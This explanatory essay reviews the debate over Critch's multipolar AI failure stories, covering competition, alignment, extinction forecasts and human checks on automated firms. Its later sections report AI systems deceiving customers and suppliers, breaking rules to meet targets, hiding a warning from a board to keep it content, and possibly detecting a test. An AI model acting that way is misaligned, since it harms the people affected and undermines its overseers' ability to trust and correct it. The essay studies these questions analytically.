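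Technology companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what the companies want. Critch therefore thought that one more researcher worried about extinction would do more good by studying how companies and countries that use AI could bargain with and govern one another. He granted that cheaper alignment would make companies less tempted to skip check-ins. He also agreed with the AI researcher Rohin Shah that the story would not be very plausible if either of its two failures, in alignment or in coordination, became much less severe. The claim that obedience isn't enough therefore covers only the degree of obedience that companies will pay for, and Critch allowed that much better alignment might prevent the disaster.

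One of the remedies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also requires more than obedience, because everyone and everything taking part must have a strong preference against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. An automated CEO that merely obeys is only as careful as its board, but one with this preference might sometimes refuse an order.

### What the companies pursue

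Few owners want production for its own sake, and Christiano asked why any company in the 2021 stories would try to maximise it if the company was aligned with its shareholders. In the 2023 version, the software copies aims such as profit and market share from business leaders. These aims look less like a malfunction, because executives already seem to pursue them.

Copying people's decisions is still different from doing what they want. A mine manager might gladly spend more on safety but be unable to afford it while rival mines don't. Software that learns from this manager's decisions might learn to give safety little weight, and keep neglecting it even after competition eased and the mine could afford better. Critch and Russell don't make this argument, but it would explain why the change matters. It doesn't fully answer the critics, since an AI that really tried to do what the manager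 wanted would have asked what that was.

An AI that did everything possible to raise a company's share price could still harm the shareholders. As one commenter on the 2021 post pointed out, people can own shares in a company that poisons them, or in two companies, one of which profits by destroying the other. Critch accepted that profit isn't a perfectly aligned goal for a company, but he thought companies pursue it because they have failed to agree on anything better.

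Critch and Russell sort the risks from AI by who is responsible for them. They put the Production Web under "diffusion of responsibility", where nobody in particular is accountable. A separate category, "willful indifference", covers creators who expect their AI to do harm and allow it for profit or influence. In their example, employees complain that their company doesn't check whether its product is good for its users, but the company never seems to find a convenient time to change a strategy that makes money. The boards in the check-in account, which drop a safeguard after a warning, seem to belong partly in both categories.

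### People who accept being replaced

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch calls the gradual path to extinction "industrial dehumanization". The process resembles the Production Web, with humanity dying out through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three. But he now expects it to happen because a small and increasingly powerful part of humanity will accept it. He calls their attitude "successionism", which means foreseeing and accepting that AI will replace humanity within our lifetimes.

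In this account, the failure can happen even if the AI is completely obedient, because its owners don't particularly care about humanity as a whole and perhaps not much about their own survival. Critch concludes that technical work on obedience doesn't solve the problem. In another post, Critch argues more broadly that no field of technical research, including AI alignment, is sure to help humanity, because so much depends on how people apply the results.

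Critch gives a 35% chance of extinction through an early loss of control over the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do any intellectual work a person can do), and he puts 28 of those 35 percentage points before 2030. He gives the gradual path to extinction another 50%, with 40 of those 50 points falling between 2030 and 2040 and the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. That leaves about a 15% chance of survival.

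Critch told a reader that the 35% and the 50% don't overlap. An early loss of control that leads to extinction through automated industry counts towards the 35%. His figures therefore imply that humanity has a 65% chance of getting through the arrival of AGI and, if it does, about a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out later.

The post first appeared on 12 October 2024 as *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). Critch later changed the title and reworded his explanation of where his AGI forecast comes from. In a reply to a reader, he quoted a passage that gives 44 points for the gradual path between 2030 and 2040. The post now gives 40, which is correct if the figure is 80% of 50.

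His estimates in 2021 were much lower. He gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. The comparison is rough because the 10% was a minimum and the events differ slightly. In 2021 Critch specified that the extinction would be involuntary, but by 2024 he was calling the process "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans".

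His evidence for that small fraction comes from talking to hundreds of colleagues. He thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He gives the same range for humanity as a whole, but AI developers are an unusual group, and what people tell a colleague about the fate of humanity may not predict what they would do if they ran a mining company. One reader objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, and that the harder problem is getting them to agree that it is coming.

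Critch lists people with very different motives. Some would welcome AI successors because they are angry at humanity, think of AI systems as humanity's children, or have fallen in love with an AI. Others care more about their own goals or tribe than about humanity, or don't look beyond the next few years. Critch compares these people to arms dealers, tobacco companies and oil executives. A director who says "done is better than perfect" isn't very different from them. If most of the people Critch has in mind are selfish or short-sighted, his account has changed less since 2021 than the new word suggests.

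Competition could also make such a small minority powerful. Suppose 5% of owners don't care what happens to people. They will skip any check-in that slows them down, and if skipping check-ins is profitable, their companies will grow faster than the rest. More cautious owners will then have to copy them or fall behind. If skipping check-ins gives a company little or no advantage, the 5% will remain a small minority. Critch had suggested something similar in 2021, in an argument about rival cultures in which the technology stayed aligned with people who didn't care about preserving humanity.

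Owners who don't mind how the race ends would be harder to bargain with than boards that regret it. The boards would all gain from an agreement to slow down, but such owners would have little reason to sign one, so somebody else would have to restrain them. Critch has responded by co-founding a healthcare company. Healthcare serves people rather than machines, so he hopes a strong healthcare industry will have a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive.

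## The case that the stories need misaligned AI

Critch's critics accept much of what he says about competition. They object to the end of the stories, where companies stop doing anything for the people who own them. Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, argued in the comments on the 2021 post that a company whose AI was aligned with its owner wouldn't do this. Competition may have spread the AI and hurried people into trusting it, but they think misalignment causes the deaths.

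### What the critics say

Kosoy didn't see why the stories called for anything beyond ordinary alignment research, because the management assistants and DAOs already fail their own users. She agreed that a world with many AI systems has some additional problems. Systems that serve different people might get stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them. Aligned AI might also have to compete with unaligned AI, in which case making it safe mustn't make it any less capable. She suspected that this requirement can't be fully met, so aligned AI would need a large head start. But she didn't find either problem in the stories as written.

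Critch asked how Kosoy knew that the systems were misaligned, and whether she had inferred it from the bad ending or from a particular decision. He offered to explain how a well-aligned AI could have made any decision she named. The challenge was fair because a group can reach a terrible result even when each member's choices make sense for that member.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* says the companies' "true objectives" are the opaque ones that early training left in the software. Christiano replied that this amounted to saying outright that the firms are misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to use Christiano's word. The critics are therefore largely right about story 1a as written. It is harder to say whether Critch could remove the sentence about the companies' objectives and keep the ending.

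Christiano thought the stories need misaligned AI. He agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal. A firm with an aligned AI would also automate, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as anyone else. But competition doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. An aligned firm would give its earnings to its shareholders or spend them as the shareholders wished, so Christiano asked at what point its resources would stop benefiting them.

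Market selection favors firms that produce, whatever their reason for producing, so it doesn't explain why a firm would come to value production for its own sake. Christiano could think of only two ways this might happen. Someone who wanted production as a means to something else might have handed the work to an AI that pursues it as an end, which is an alignment failure. Or a new goal-directed process might have arisen from the production web as a whole, but Critch doesn't describe one.

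Christiano also thought the argument applied just as well to people. Human businesses compete, the productive ones gain influence, and most of what they make ends up as things people want. He didn't see why this would change if aligned AI took over from the humans. Critch replied that humanity may already be on a slippery slope, since many people feel used by their employers in ways that have little to do with their values. According to another comment in the thread, this shows an economy serving some people better than others, whereas the firms in the stories fail their own shareholders.

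Critch described an automated CEO that keeps its board content with each decision, given the competition, and holds fewer and fewer check-ins. Christiano called this "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and will return them only if you check every day, and to someone who behaves well only when observed, knowing that the rest of what they do will kill you. In his view, the systems in the stories know they could do something much better for their owners but don't care. He thought people would get systems like these if they made no progress on alignment and put existing machine learning in charge of companies.

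Shulman gave competition a larger role. He thought it was the main reason people would give badly aligned systems "long enough leashes to bring catastrophe", and he thought it quite possible that software from several companies or countries would take part in a revolt. One developer might gain ground by skipping alignment work and release systems that outcompete the rest, or a flaw in a leading company's software might spread to everyone who uses it. But he thought most of the risk would disappear if each AI tried to help its owner, with roughly human competence, and didn't lie to or kill the owner. He thought this partly because honest AI advisers would also warn governments.

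### One company in a drying valley

Critch's stories describe few of the systems' concrete decisions, and Christiano complained that this made it hard to judge whether any particular system was misaligned. An invented example shows more clearly where they disagree. Suppose a company is one of 20 identical chip makers in a valley, all drawing on a river that also supplies the farms. The company earns $200 million a year and has 20,000 shareholders, most of whom live in the valley. An automated CEO runs the company, and the board has told it to act without checking in.

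One day the AI CEO's forecasts show that the farms will run dry within ten years if every company expands as planned. If the AI is trying to do what its board wants, it tells the board regardless of the rule about check-ins, because a board that wants fewer interruptions still wants to hear about an emergency. If the AI is only trying to keep the board content, it reports record output and leaves out the forecast. Critch's story needs a case in between, where the AI is loyal but its warning doesn't arrive or has no effect.

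The AI might be loyal but fail to see the shortage coming. A commenter suggested that, in the same post's war stories, leaders might trust military systems that are loyal but bad at judging how a conflict will go. Shulman doubted that people would irreversibly hand over so much to systems that incompetent. He expected an AI powerful enough for the job to give reasonable forecasts of disaster. The commenter replied that leaders might overrate a system in one field because it did well in others, especially if they were in a hurry. A company's board could make the same mistake, but a river's level is easier to predict than the course of a war.

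Suppose the warning arrives. Halving the company's water use would cost it 30 million dollars a year and save only 2.5% of the chip makers' total, and the other 19 companies might take that water anyway. A well-informed board could reluctantly tell the CEO to keep pumping. Aligned and misaligned AI would then both keep pumping, as would the other companies, and the farms would fail although nobody wanted them to. Critch can tell this part of the story with aligned AI in every company.

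The two readings also differ on how the CEO would spend the 200 million. Suppose desalinated water and imported food would cost 2,000 dollars a year per shareholder, or 40 million dollars in all. An aligned CEO would buy them, because the shareholders would obviously prefer food and water to another factory, and would still have 160 million to invest. A misaligned CEO would put all 200 million into new factories, and the shareholders would starve while their wealth grew on paper.

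The shareholders of a loyal company would starve too only if the 40 million slowed its growth so much that rivals drove it out of business, or if nobody was selling food at any price. Christiano thinks the cost of looking after people is far too small to decide which companies win.

The example also shows that aligning an AI with its owner guarantees little for everyone else. The CEO does not work for farm workers who own no shares, so their survival depends on governments or on somebody's generosity. An enormous disaster, though not human extinction, could therefore happen even if every company's AI were loyal.

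Oxygen is a harder case for the critics than water. A company can supply its shareholders with water whatever its rivals do, but it can't protect the atmosphere alone. If factories were using up the oxygen, well-informed boards with loyal CEOs could all prefer an agreement to stop and still fail to reach one, though sealed buildings might save some shareholders. So Critch's ending is easier to reach with aligned AI if the companies destroy something that no single company can replace.

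### Critch's answer

Critch thought readers would see the stories as cases of bargaining failure. When they didn't, he apologised and said he should have used the phrase more often. He had instead referred to the political scientist Allan Dafoe's work on cooperative AI and to an essay by Scott Alexander, who uses the name of the god Moloch for systems that everyone hates but nobody stops.

He then suggested how a company could lose its purpose without anyone betraying it. Some parts of a company are good at making deals with other companies. Competition selects these parts for speed and simple aims, so they give less weight to human survival than the company as a whole did. They gradually take the company over. Each of their moves is good for the company if the other companies' behaviour is held fixed, so they seem aligned to the board. The same thing happens at other companies, and together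 the deal-making parts overwhelm the people they were supposed to serve.

Christiano asked for a concrete example of why the widget industries of the United States and China would cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. American firms that gave their know-how to Chinese firms would lose money and shrink, while firms that sold it for a good price would grow, and selling it would also benefit the United States. Critch suggested that two highly automated monopolies could negotiate quickly enough to agree on lower prices for each other when both would gain. But two companies that served their shareholders faithfully would make the same deal. His example shows that automated companies bargain well, but not why this should favour the ones that don't care about people.

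Another commenter suggested a simpler version of the problem, in which two powerful AI systems each put nine tenths of their weight on human values and one tenth on controlling resources. Both are mostly aligned, but competition between them might still make the Earth uninhabitable.

As an invented example, suppose two AI systems each give a weight of 0.1 to their own resources and 0.9 to human welfare. Each system that grabs resources lowers human welfare by 5 points. If only one grabs, it gains 50 points of resources and the other loses 50, but if both do, the gains and losses cancel out. A system that grabs alone scores 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, while the one that held back scores −9.5. If both grab, each scores −9, and if both hold back, each scores zero. Whatever the other does, a system scores half a point more by grabbing, so two systems that care mostly about people end up harming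 them. If the weight on resources were 0.05 instead, both would hold back.

This seems to support the critics, since a little more alignment solves the problem, but the one tenth could come from the AI's owner rather than from a fault in the AI. An owner might care mostly about humanity and a little about staying ahead of a rival. An AI that copied those priorities perfectly would grab too, and making it more faithful to the owner wouldn't help. Critch's argument is much more convincing if the unwanted motive belongs to the owner, as it does in his later account of people who accept humanity's replacement.

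The commenter also had doubts about the example. AI systems that plan by asking what people would approve of wouldn't compete ruthlessly, because people wouldn't approve of the result. A system that was bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources, so it might not become powerful enough to matter.

### Rohin Shah's middle view

Some months before Critch's post, Christiano had written his own story about how AI might bring disaster. The post reminded him to publish it as *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He called the two stories similar in many ways, but his explores what might happen if alignment turns out to be hard.

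Rohin Shah reviewed Critch's and Christiano's stories in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, and found both fairly reasonable descriptions of one kind of failure. Critch puts more of the blame on people's failure to coordinate, while Christiano blames a failure of alignment in his title. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that the story is plausible only if both failures occur.

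If Shah is right, "the stories need misaligned AI" and "the stories need a failure to coordinate" are both true, so neither side can settle the argument by proving its own claim. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment fails badly and, if it does, a 50% chance that people fail to coordinate in time. The chance of disaster is then 20%, and halving either probability reduces it to 10%. The choice between working on alignment and working on coordination therefore depends on which probability is easier to halve. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but he thought that a person's own interests should count for more in the choice.

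By 2024, Critch no longer agreed. He thought humanity could die out even with obedient AI, because some owners would accept that outcome. In that account, extinction no longer requires a failure of alignment, whereas Shah's view makes such a failure half of the problem.

### The word "aligned" and what remains

Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. If it means that a system is good for humanity in the end, any AI that helps to kill everyone is misaligned by definition. One commenter concluded that Critch's and Christiano's stories differed only in what they called the systems. Before Critch's post, the researcher Katja Grace had described a similar puzzle, in which a businessman called Bob knowingly lets AI systems spend the universe's resources on thriving businesses because he prefers that to a long and glorious human future. One could call this misuse by Bob, misaligned AI,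 or an accident by the people who left the decision to him.

Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment is narrower, because it depends only on whether the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Under this definition, the CEO in the valley that hides the forecast is misaligned, while the CEO that warns the board and then pumps when the board orders it to is aligned, even though the farms dry up. People who accept this definition can agree about what each CEO did and still disagree about what to do next.

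According to one reader of the thread, Christiano thinks it is basically always easier to fix the AI at the source, while Critch thinks it is sometimes more realistic to reduce the competitive pressure and build better oversight. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch calls the two kinds of remedy complementary and "arguably necessary". Alignment researchers have a clearer target than people trying to reduce competitive pressure. Critch admits that someone still has to work out how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would persuade its companies that a new way of dealing with one another is more cooperative.

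Critch advised new researchers to study bargaining, relying on companies to pay for alignment. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, so each one made a large difference. New fields take years to grow, and AI might advance too quickly for anyone to start late. He also expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems like those in Critch's stories, which please the board and pass the best audits people can carry out.

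This last point slightly weakens both positions. If companies pay only for AI that looks aligned, Critch can't rely on them to solve alignment. But the remaining misalignment would then come from market incentives, which are Critch's subject, and researchers who found a better alignment method would still have to get companies to use it.

### Experiments on competition and honesty

Competition could also cause misalignment directly, by rewarding companies for training their AI to behave badly. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open language models, one Qwen and one Llama, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played the members of an audience and chose between competing texts. The researchers then trained the two models on the winning texts, in some runs adding the audience's reasons, and checked whether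 the models had become less honest.

A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The 188.6% is a relative increase, so disinformation nearly tripled but could still have been rare. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

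Both sides can use this result. Critics can say that the models disobeyed an explicit instruction, which is an ordinary alignment failure that better training might prevent. Critch can reply that training for competitive success produced the failure, and that a company that refused to train its model this way would lose some sales. But the models misled customers and voters, not the company they worked for, so the experiment doesn't show an automated CEO turning against its board. It also doesn't isolate competition, since a monopolist that trained software to persuade people might get much the same effect. And in a real market, customers could return a bad product or warn their friends, which would make lying less profitable, but the simulated customers couldn't do either.

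An experiment that varied the source of the pressure gives the critics more support. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 leading models 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking a rule. Each task had two versions, one that ordered the model to hit the target and one that only gave it an incentive to do so. This helps distinguish models that follow bad orders from models that misbehave on their own initiative. The models' rates of rule-breaking ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of the 12 between 30% and 50%. The models often recognised the same actions as unethical when the researchers asked them separately.

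Since all the models faced the same targets, the gap between 1.3% and 71.4% must come largely from how developers built and trained them. Christiano would expect this if the fault is in the AI and people can fix it there. Critch could answer that the experiment doesn't show which model companies would buy. If the model that breaks rules earns them more, and the damage falls on somebody else, the existence of a well-behaved model won't be enough to stop them from buying the other one.

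A 2026 test comes closer to that situation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business for a year and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. As the company reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model made more money than any model before it. It also promised a customer a refund that it never paid, and falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them.

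This result favours Critch more than the others do, because the AI harmed outsiders while pursuing the goal its operator had set. The critics can reply that few owners who say "whatever it takes" mean fraud, and that an AI trying to do what its owner wanted would have inferred this. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had detected that it was in a simulation, so it might treat real customers better.

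## How much does a firm gain by dropping human checks?

Critch argued that companies with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to beat companies with other goals, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano accepted that owners who reinvest everything gain on owners who spend part of their income on people, but he thought they would gain very slowly. In a comment on the 2021 post, he imagined an economy where the average savings rate is 99% and his own is 95%. By the time that economy had grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, his share of the world would have fallen "by about half". The two men disagreed about how fast such owners gain, and the answer depends on what a company has to give up to keep humans involved.

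### Paying for people

The savings rate in Christiano's example is the share of resources that an owner or firm reinvests in growth rather than consumes. His "about half" is a reasonable rough estimate, but the exact figure depends on what the 95% savings rate is a percentage of.

Suppose that each time the economy doubles, the average owner consumes 1% of their wealth and Christiano consumes 5%. With each doubling, his share of total wealth shrinks to 0.95/0.99 of what it was, or about 96%. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, which leaves him with about 58% of his original share.

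The percentages should probably apply to income, since a company is more likely to keep most of its earnings and pay out the rest. An owner's wealth then grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. If the economy grows by a factor of G, Christiano's wealth grows by a factor of G^(0.95/0.99). When G is 10,000, his wealth multiplies by about 6,900, and his share falls to about 69% of what it was.

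The same formula gives the result for owners who save less, in an economy where the average is still 99%.

| Share of income reinvested | Growth in the owner's wealth | Owner's share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

An owner who spends half of all income ends up with a tiny share of the economy, although that owner is 105 times richer than before. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on people being cheap to provide for. He thought that keeping everyone safe and living as well as they do now would take very little of a rapidly growing economy.

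He could have made the point more strongly, because spending on food, water and housing need not grow with the economy. If that spending starts at 5% of an owner's income and then stays fixed, the owner's share never falls below 95% of its starting level, even against rivals who consume nothing. Nearly all the loss happens early, while the spending is still a noticeable part of income.

This works only if the bill stays the same. In Critch's stories, machines use up the farmland and water that people need. If factories bid up the price of farmland as fast as the economy grows, the bill remains at 5% of income, and the owner's outcome is again close to the top row of the table. That is still a slow decline, but the bill could also rise faster than income.

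A person can still live comfortably on a shrinking share of a much larger economy. Christiano thought that differences in saving would do harm mainly through insecure property rights, a race to claim resources in space, or war between blocs that save at different rates. He added that taxes usually move far more than a few percent of income from high savers to low savers. Low-tax countries might grow relative to the rest, but he expected this to happen even more slowly, and to matter much less than what countries take from each other in wars.

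To support his view that caring about people puts a competitor at little disadvantage, he pointed to an older argument of Shulman's about settling space. Shulman imagined one civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy lives, and another that only wants to spread. He argued that the first could spread almost exactly as fast as the second if it waited until it had reached the most distant galaxies within its range before creating happy lives. Its probes would have to carry instructions for this, but these would be so small compared with the engines, fuel and navigation data that they might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that patient settlers could do this, and added that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

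A company could copy the strategy by reinvesting almost everything now and paying its shareholders later. The shareholders would still need money for food, but they could put off most other spending. They would also have to trust the company to use the growth for their benefit years later.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take only a tiny amount of resources in the long run. He disagreed about the early years, when several powers have advanced AI and none is in control. He thought that companies or countries that cared only about gaining power could quickly outcompete the rest during that period.

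### Waiting for people

A company that keeps human checks may lose speed as well as money. Suppose two firms start at the same size, but one grows by 30% a year and the other, which waits for people to approve its decisions, grows by 20%. The slower firm will have about 31% of their combined size after ten years and about 8% after thirty.

Christiano's owner lost about a third of the original share while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The slower firm loses more than that, going from 50% to 31%, while its rival grows only 14-fold. The mathematics is the same in both cases. Growing at 20% when a rival grows at 30% is like reinvesting 70% of one's income when the rival reinvests all of it. The firms diverge so quickly because a gap of ten percentage points in growth is very large. The two sides disagree about whether human checks slow a firm's growth by anything like that much.

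Suppose the software's part of a decision takes *m* hours, a person's approval adds *h* hours, and the company asks for approval on a fraction *f* of its decisions. If the company makes decisions one after another, it works at *m*/(*m* + *fh*) of the speed it would reach without approvals. The table shows the result when an approval takes a day.

| Software's time per decision | Speed if people approve everything | Speed if people approve one decision in 100 |
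|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1 day | 50% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 81% |
| 1 minute | less than 0.1% | 6% |

When work takes a month, waiting a day for a person's approval hardly matters. As software does the work faster, the same wait takes up a larger share of the total time. A fixed amount of food, by contrast, becomes a smaller burden as an economy grows.

Story 1d in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is an extreme case. Each automated factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more like itself every day until it runs out of resources. The number of factories grows at least sixfold a day, and 10,000-fold in a little over five days. An owner could divert 5% of the output to people and keep most of the original share, but stopping once for a day to ask the board what it wanted would leave the owner with a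 sixth as many factories as a rival that carried on.

Real companies can reduce the delay by asking a human about fewer decisions, as in the last column of the table, or by letting other work continue while they wait. Checks also catch expensive errors, so the loss of speed overstates what a company would gain by dropping the checks. And something other than decisions may be holding a company back. If it is waiting for a building permit, it gains nothing by deciding in a minute.

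Investors, however, would tend to add to the disadvantage of being slow. A company that earns less because it is slow has more trouble raising money, since lenders and shareholders would prefer its faster rival. Paying generous dividends does not have the same effect, because a company with good projects can borrow to fund them and so need not grow more slowly than one that pays none.

Christiano could accept nearly all of this, because an aligned company in his sense would already understand its shareholders' wishes fairly well and would rarely have to wait for their approval. Shulman's probes also act without asking people for permission. In both arguments, serving people is only a small competitive disadvantage because the machines carry out their wishes without supervision.

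If the machines are less reliable, people have to keep checking them, and a company that cares about its shareholders loses time. Christiano acknowledged this. He thought the pressures Critch described were too weak to matter "before the end of time", unless aligning an AI with its owner turned out to be hard. He regarded alignment as the main source of extra burden, so he thought the natural remedy was to reduce that burden. Critch replied that the difficulty of coordinating would by default add a large burden of its own, even for systems whose owners wanted to preserve human values.

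### The rival cultures

When Christiano asked where the advantage would come from, Critch answered with a story about two cultures, A and B. Both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a faction called A′ begins to put efficient business practices ahead of those values. The change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B never meet to agree on rules against it.

The faction A′ comes to dominate public debate in A. It makes A more productive, for instance by developing fully automated companies, until A begins to overtake or threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over A′. B responds by allowing a similar faction, B′, to grow at home. At every stage the technology does what its users want, but the people with the most power increasingly don't care whether humanity survives. Eventually they lose control too, through carelessness, choice or both.

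Critch stressed that the advantages in this story are too small at each step to attract regulation, but add up. For the story to work, firm A's lead must grow fast enough to force firm B to follow, without becoming so noticeable that someone acts in time. It is hard to meet both conditions. If A grows at 4% a year and B at 3%, A takes about 72 years to become twice B's size from an equal start. B might not notice for a while, but it would also have decades to respond. At 30% and 20%, A would be twice B's size in under nine years, and B's leaders could hardly miss it. People can still notice a problem and respond late, but then their late response would be to blame as much as the size of the lead.

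Christiano asked why people who want only power, like those in A′, would outcompete people who care about human flourishing, since both can invest to gain more influence later. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to invest in companies like those of A′, or to copy them, which would spread the methods of A′ through the world. The members of A′ would also have an incentive to convince B that they did not intend to take over.

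Christiano agreed that A′ has an advantage once everyone wants to copy it, but he thought this didn't explain why A′ was worth copying in the first place. B might copy the negotiation software and keep its own goals. Copying the methods of A′ would change B's goals only if B couldn't adopt the methods without the goals. That might be true if A′ succeeded because it had stopped asking people what they wanted, because B could then match its speed only by asking its own people less often. Critch doesn't put it quite this way, but this version of his argument best explains where the advantage comes from.

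Critch also used an idea from Wei Dai, a frequent writer on LessWrong, to explain why the most production-minded parts of A and B would work together so well. Dai had suggested that groups whose members share the same values may beat more divided groups because they coordinate better, and that AI could make this more important.

Christiano's example of the American and Chinese widget industries is an objection to this step. In Dai's argument, companies with a common purpose gain an advantage by selling to one another at cost, building shared infrastructure and passing on what they have learned. But the companies in a Production Web compete for their own profit, so a monopoly among them would charge the others as much as it could. Market selection would remove companies that were generous to the others, such as one that let everyone use its infrastructure for free.

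The objection seriously weakens the idea that A′ and B′ would act together, but it weakens the simpler claim about speed less. If dropping human checks makes a widget maker much faster, American and Chinese widget makers can both drop them and still compete as fiercely as before.

### How fast markets remove slower firms

A slower company can survive for a long time if nothing drives it out. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained how markets could favour efficient firms even if no manager knew how to be efficient. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict which travellers will get far. In the same way, firms that happen to make a profit survive, and others imitate them.

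Alchian's argument supports Critch's view that competition can push an economy in a direction that nobody intends. But Alchian's survivors only need to make a profit against their actual competitors, which doesn't require being as efficient as possible. A company that holds monthly board meetings can therefore survive until enough faster rivals drive prices below its costs.

Studies of real industries suggest that competition often takes a long time to drive out less productive firms. Chad Syverson's research review, *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as a plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs, such as workers, machines and materials. About 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag typically remains a year later. If plants that far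 apart can coexist, a human check that reduced a company's output by 5% would not quickly put the company out of business.

Customer demand can help a less efficient firm survive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American producers of simple goods such as bread, sugar and ready-mixed concrete. They measured output in physical units to distinguish efficient plants from those that merely charged high prices. More efficient plants were more likely to survive, but demand for a plant's goods mattered even more. For example, a concrete plant next to a large building site can do well with old equipment. Similarly, a slow company might survive if its customers wanted a person to sign off on its work.

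These findings somewhat support the forum reviewer's doubts about how efficient the firms in the 2021 stories are. But the reviewer didn't think those doubts refuted Critch, and expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of the missing obstacles.

Automation itself might remove some of those obstacles. One plant often can't copy another's methods because those methods depend on particular people's habits and judgment, whereas a company can buy the same management software as its rival and have it running within days. An efficient firm with robots might also expand without a long search for workers. Customers might become less loyal if they left their shopping to AI agents like those in the Magentic Marketplace experiment, which mostly took the first offer that arrived.

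Copying also makes firms more alike, and this could matter more to Critch's argument. When the best plants make twice as much as the worst from the same inputs, a firm can easily absorb a 5% handicap. If every firm in an industry ran the same software on the same machines, a 5% handicap from human checks might be the largest difference between them. The American manufacturing data come from plants managed by people, so they can't show how quickly such an industry would lose its slowest firms, but they are a reason not to assume that those firms would disappear as soon as they fell behind.

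### Companies that adopt AI, and people who stop approving

There is some evidence that companies that invest in AI grow faster. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used employees' CVs to estimate how much American firms had invested in AI during the 2010s. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, particularly if they were already large, and most of this growth came through new products. That is a competitive advantage, but it has little to do with dropping human checks, and the data come from before companies had AI agents that could make their decisions.

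The evidence on newer companies is thinner. In *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, Teo (2026) cites a finding that some companies built around AI from the start have much higher revenue per employee than traditional software companies. Teo also cites research on more than 2,900 start-ups, which found that such companies tend to have smaller workforces and fewer layers of management. Teo, who runs a luxury shopping platform that uses AI, cautions that this doesn't prove small teams are more productive. Mistakes can become more expensive as a lean company handles more transactions, and nobody yet knows whether the advantage will last.

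Revenue per employee is also a poor guide to which company will win. A company with two employees and 2 million dollars in revenue has ten times the revenue per employee of a company with twenty employees and the same revenue. But if the smaller company spends its payroll savings on computing power and advertising, it may make no more profit and grow no faster. Investors are funding AI companies before this is known. Teo cites a report that venture capital funds put 144.9 billion dollars into American companies in the second quarter of 2026, with AI accounting for a substantial share of the largest deals. Investment on that scale can make AI companies grow whether or not their methods are better.

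With fewer layers of management, fewer people have to approve a decision. But Teo still recommends that customer service staff review AI drafts before customers see them, at least for expensive purchases. A faster reply is no better if it is wrong or impersonal, and customers making expensive purchases are paying partly for that review.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more direct evidence about how people's checks change with experience. It studied how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it proceed automatically. New users had all actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed around 750 sessions.

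This looks like what the boards do in Critch's story, where they gradually tell their automated CEOs to stop checking in. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.) Anthropic concluded that people were moving from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

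The change makes oversight take less time, since the agent doesn't have to stop while its user thinks. It also makes oversight depend on the user noticing a mistake before it does harm. That is often good enough for code, because a programmer can restore the previous version, but a board can't undo a signed contract or a drained wetland in the same way.

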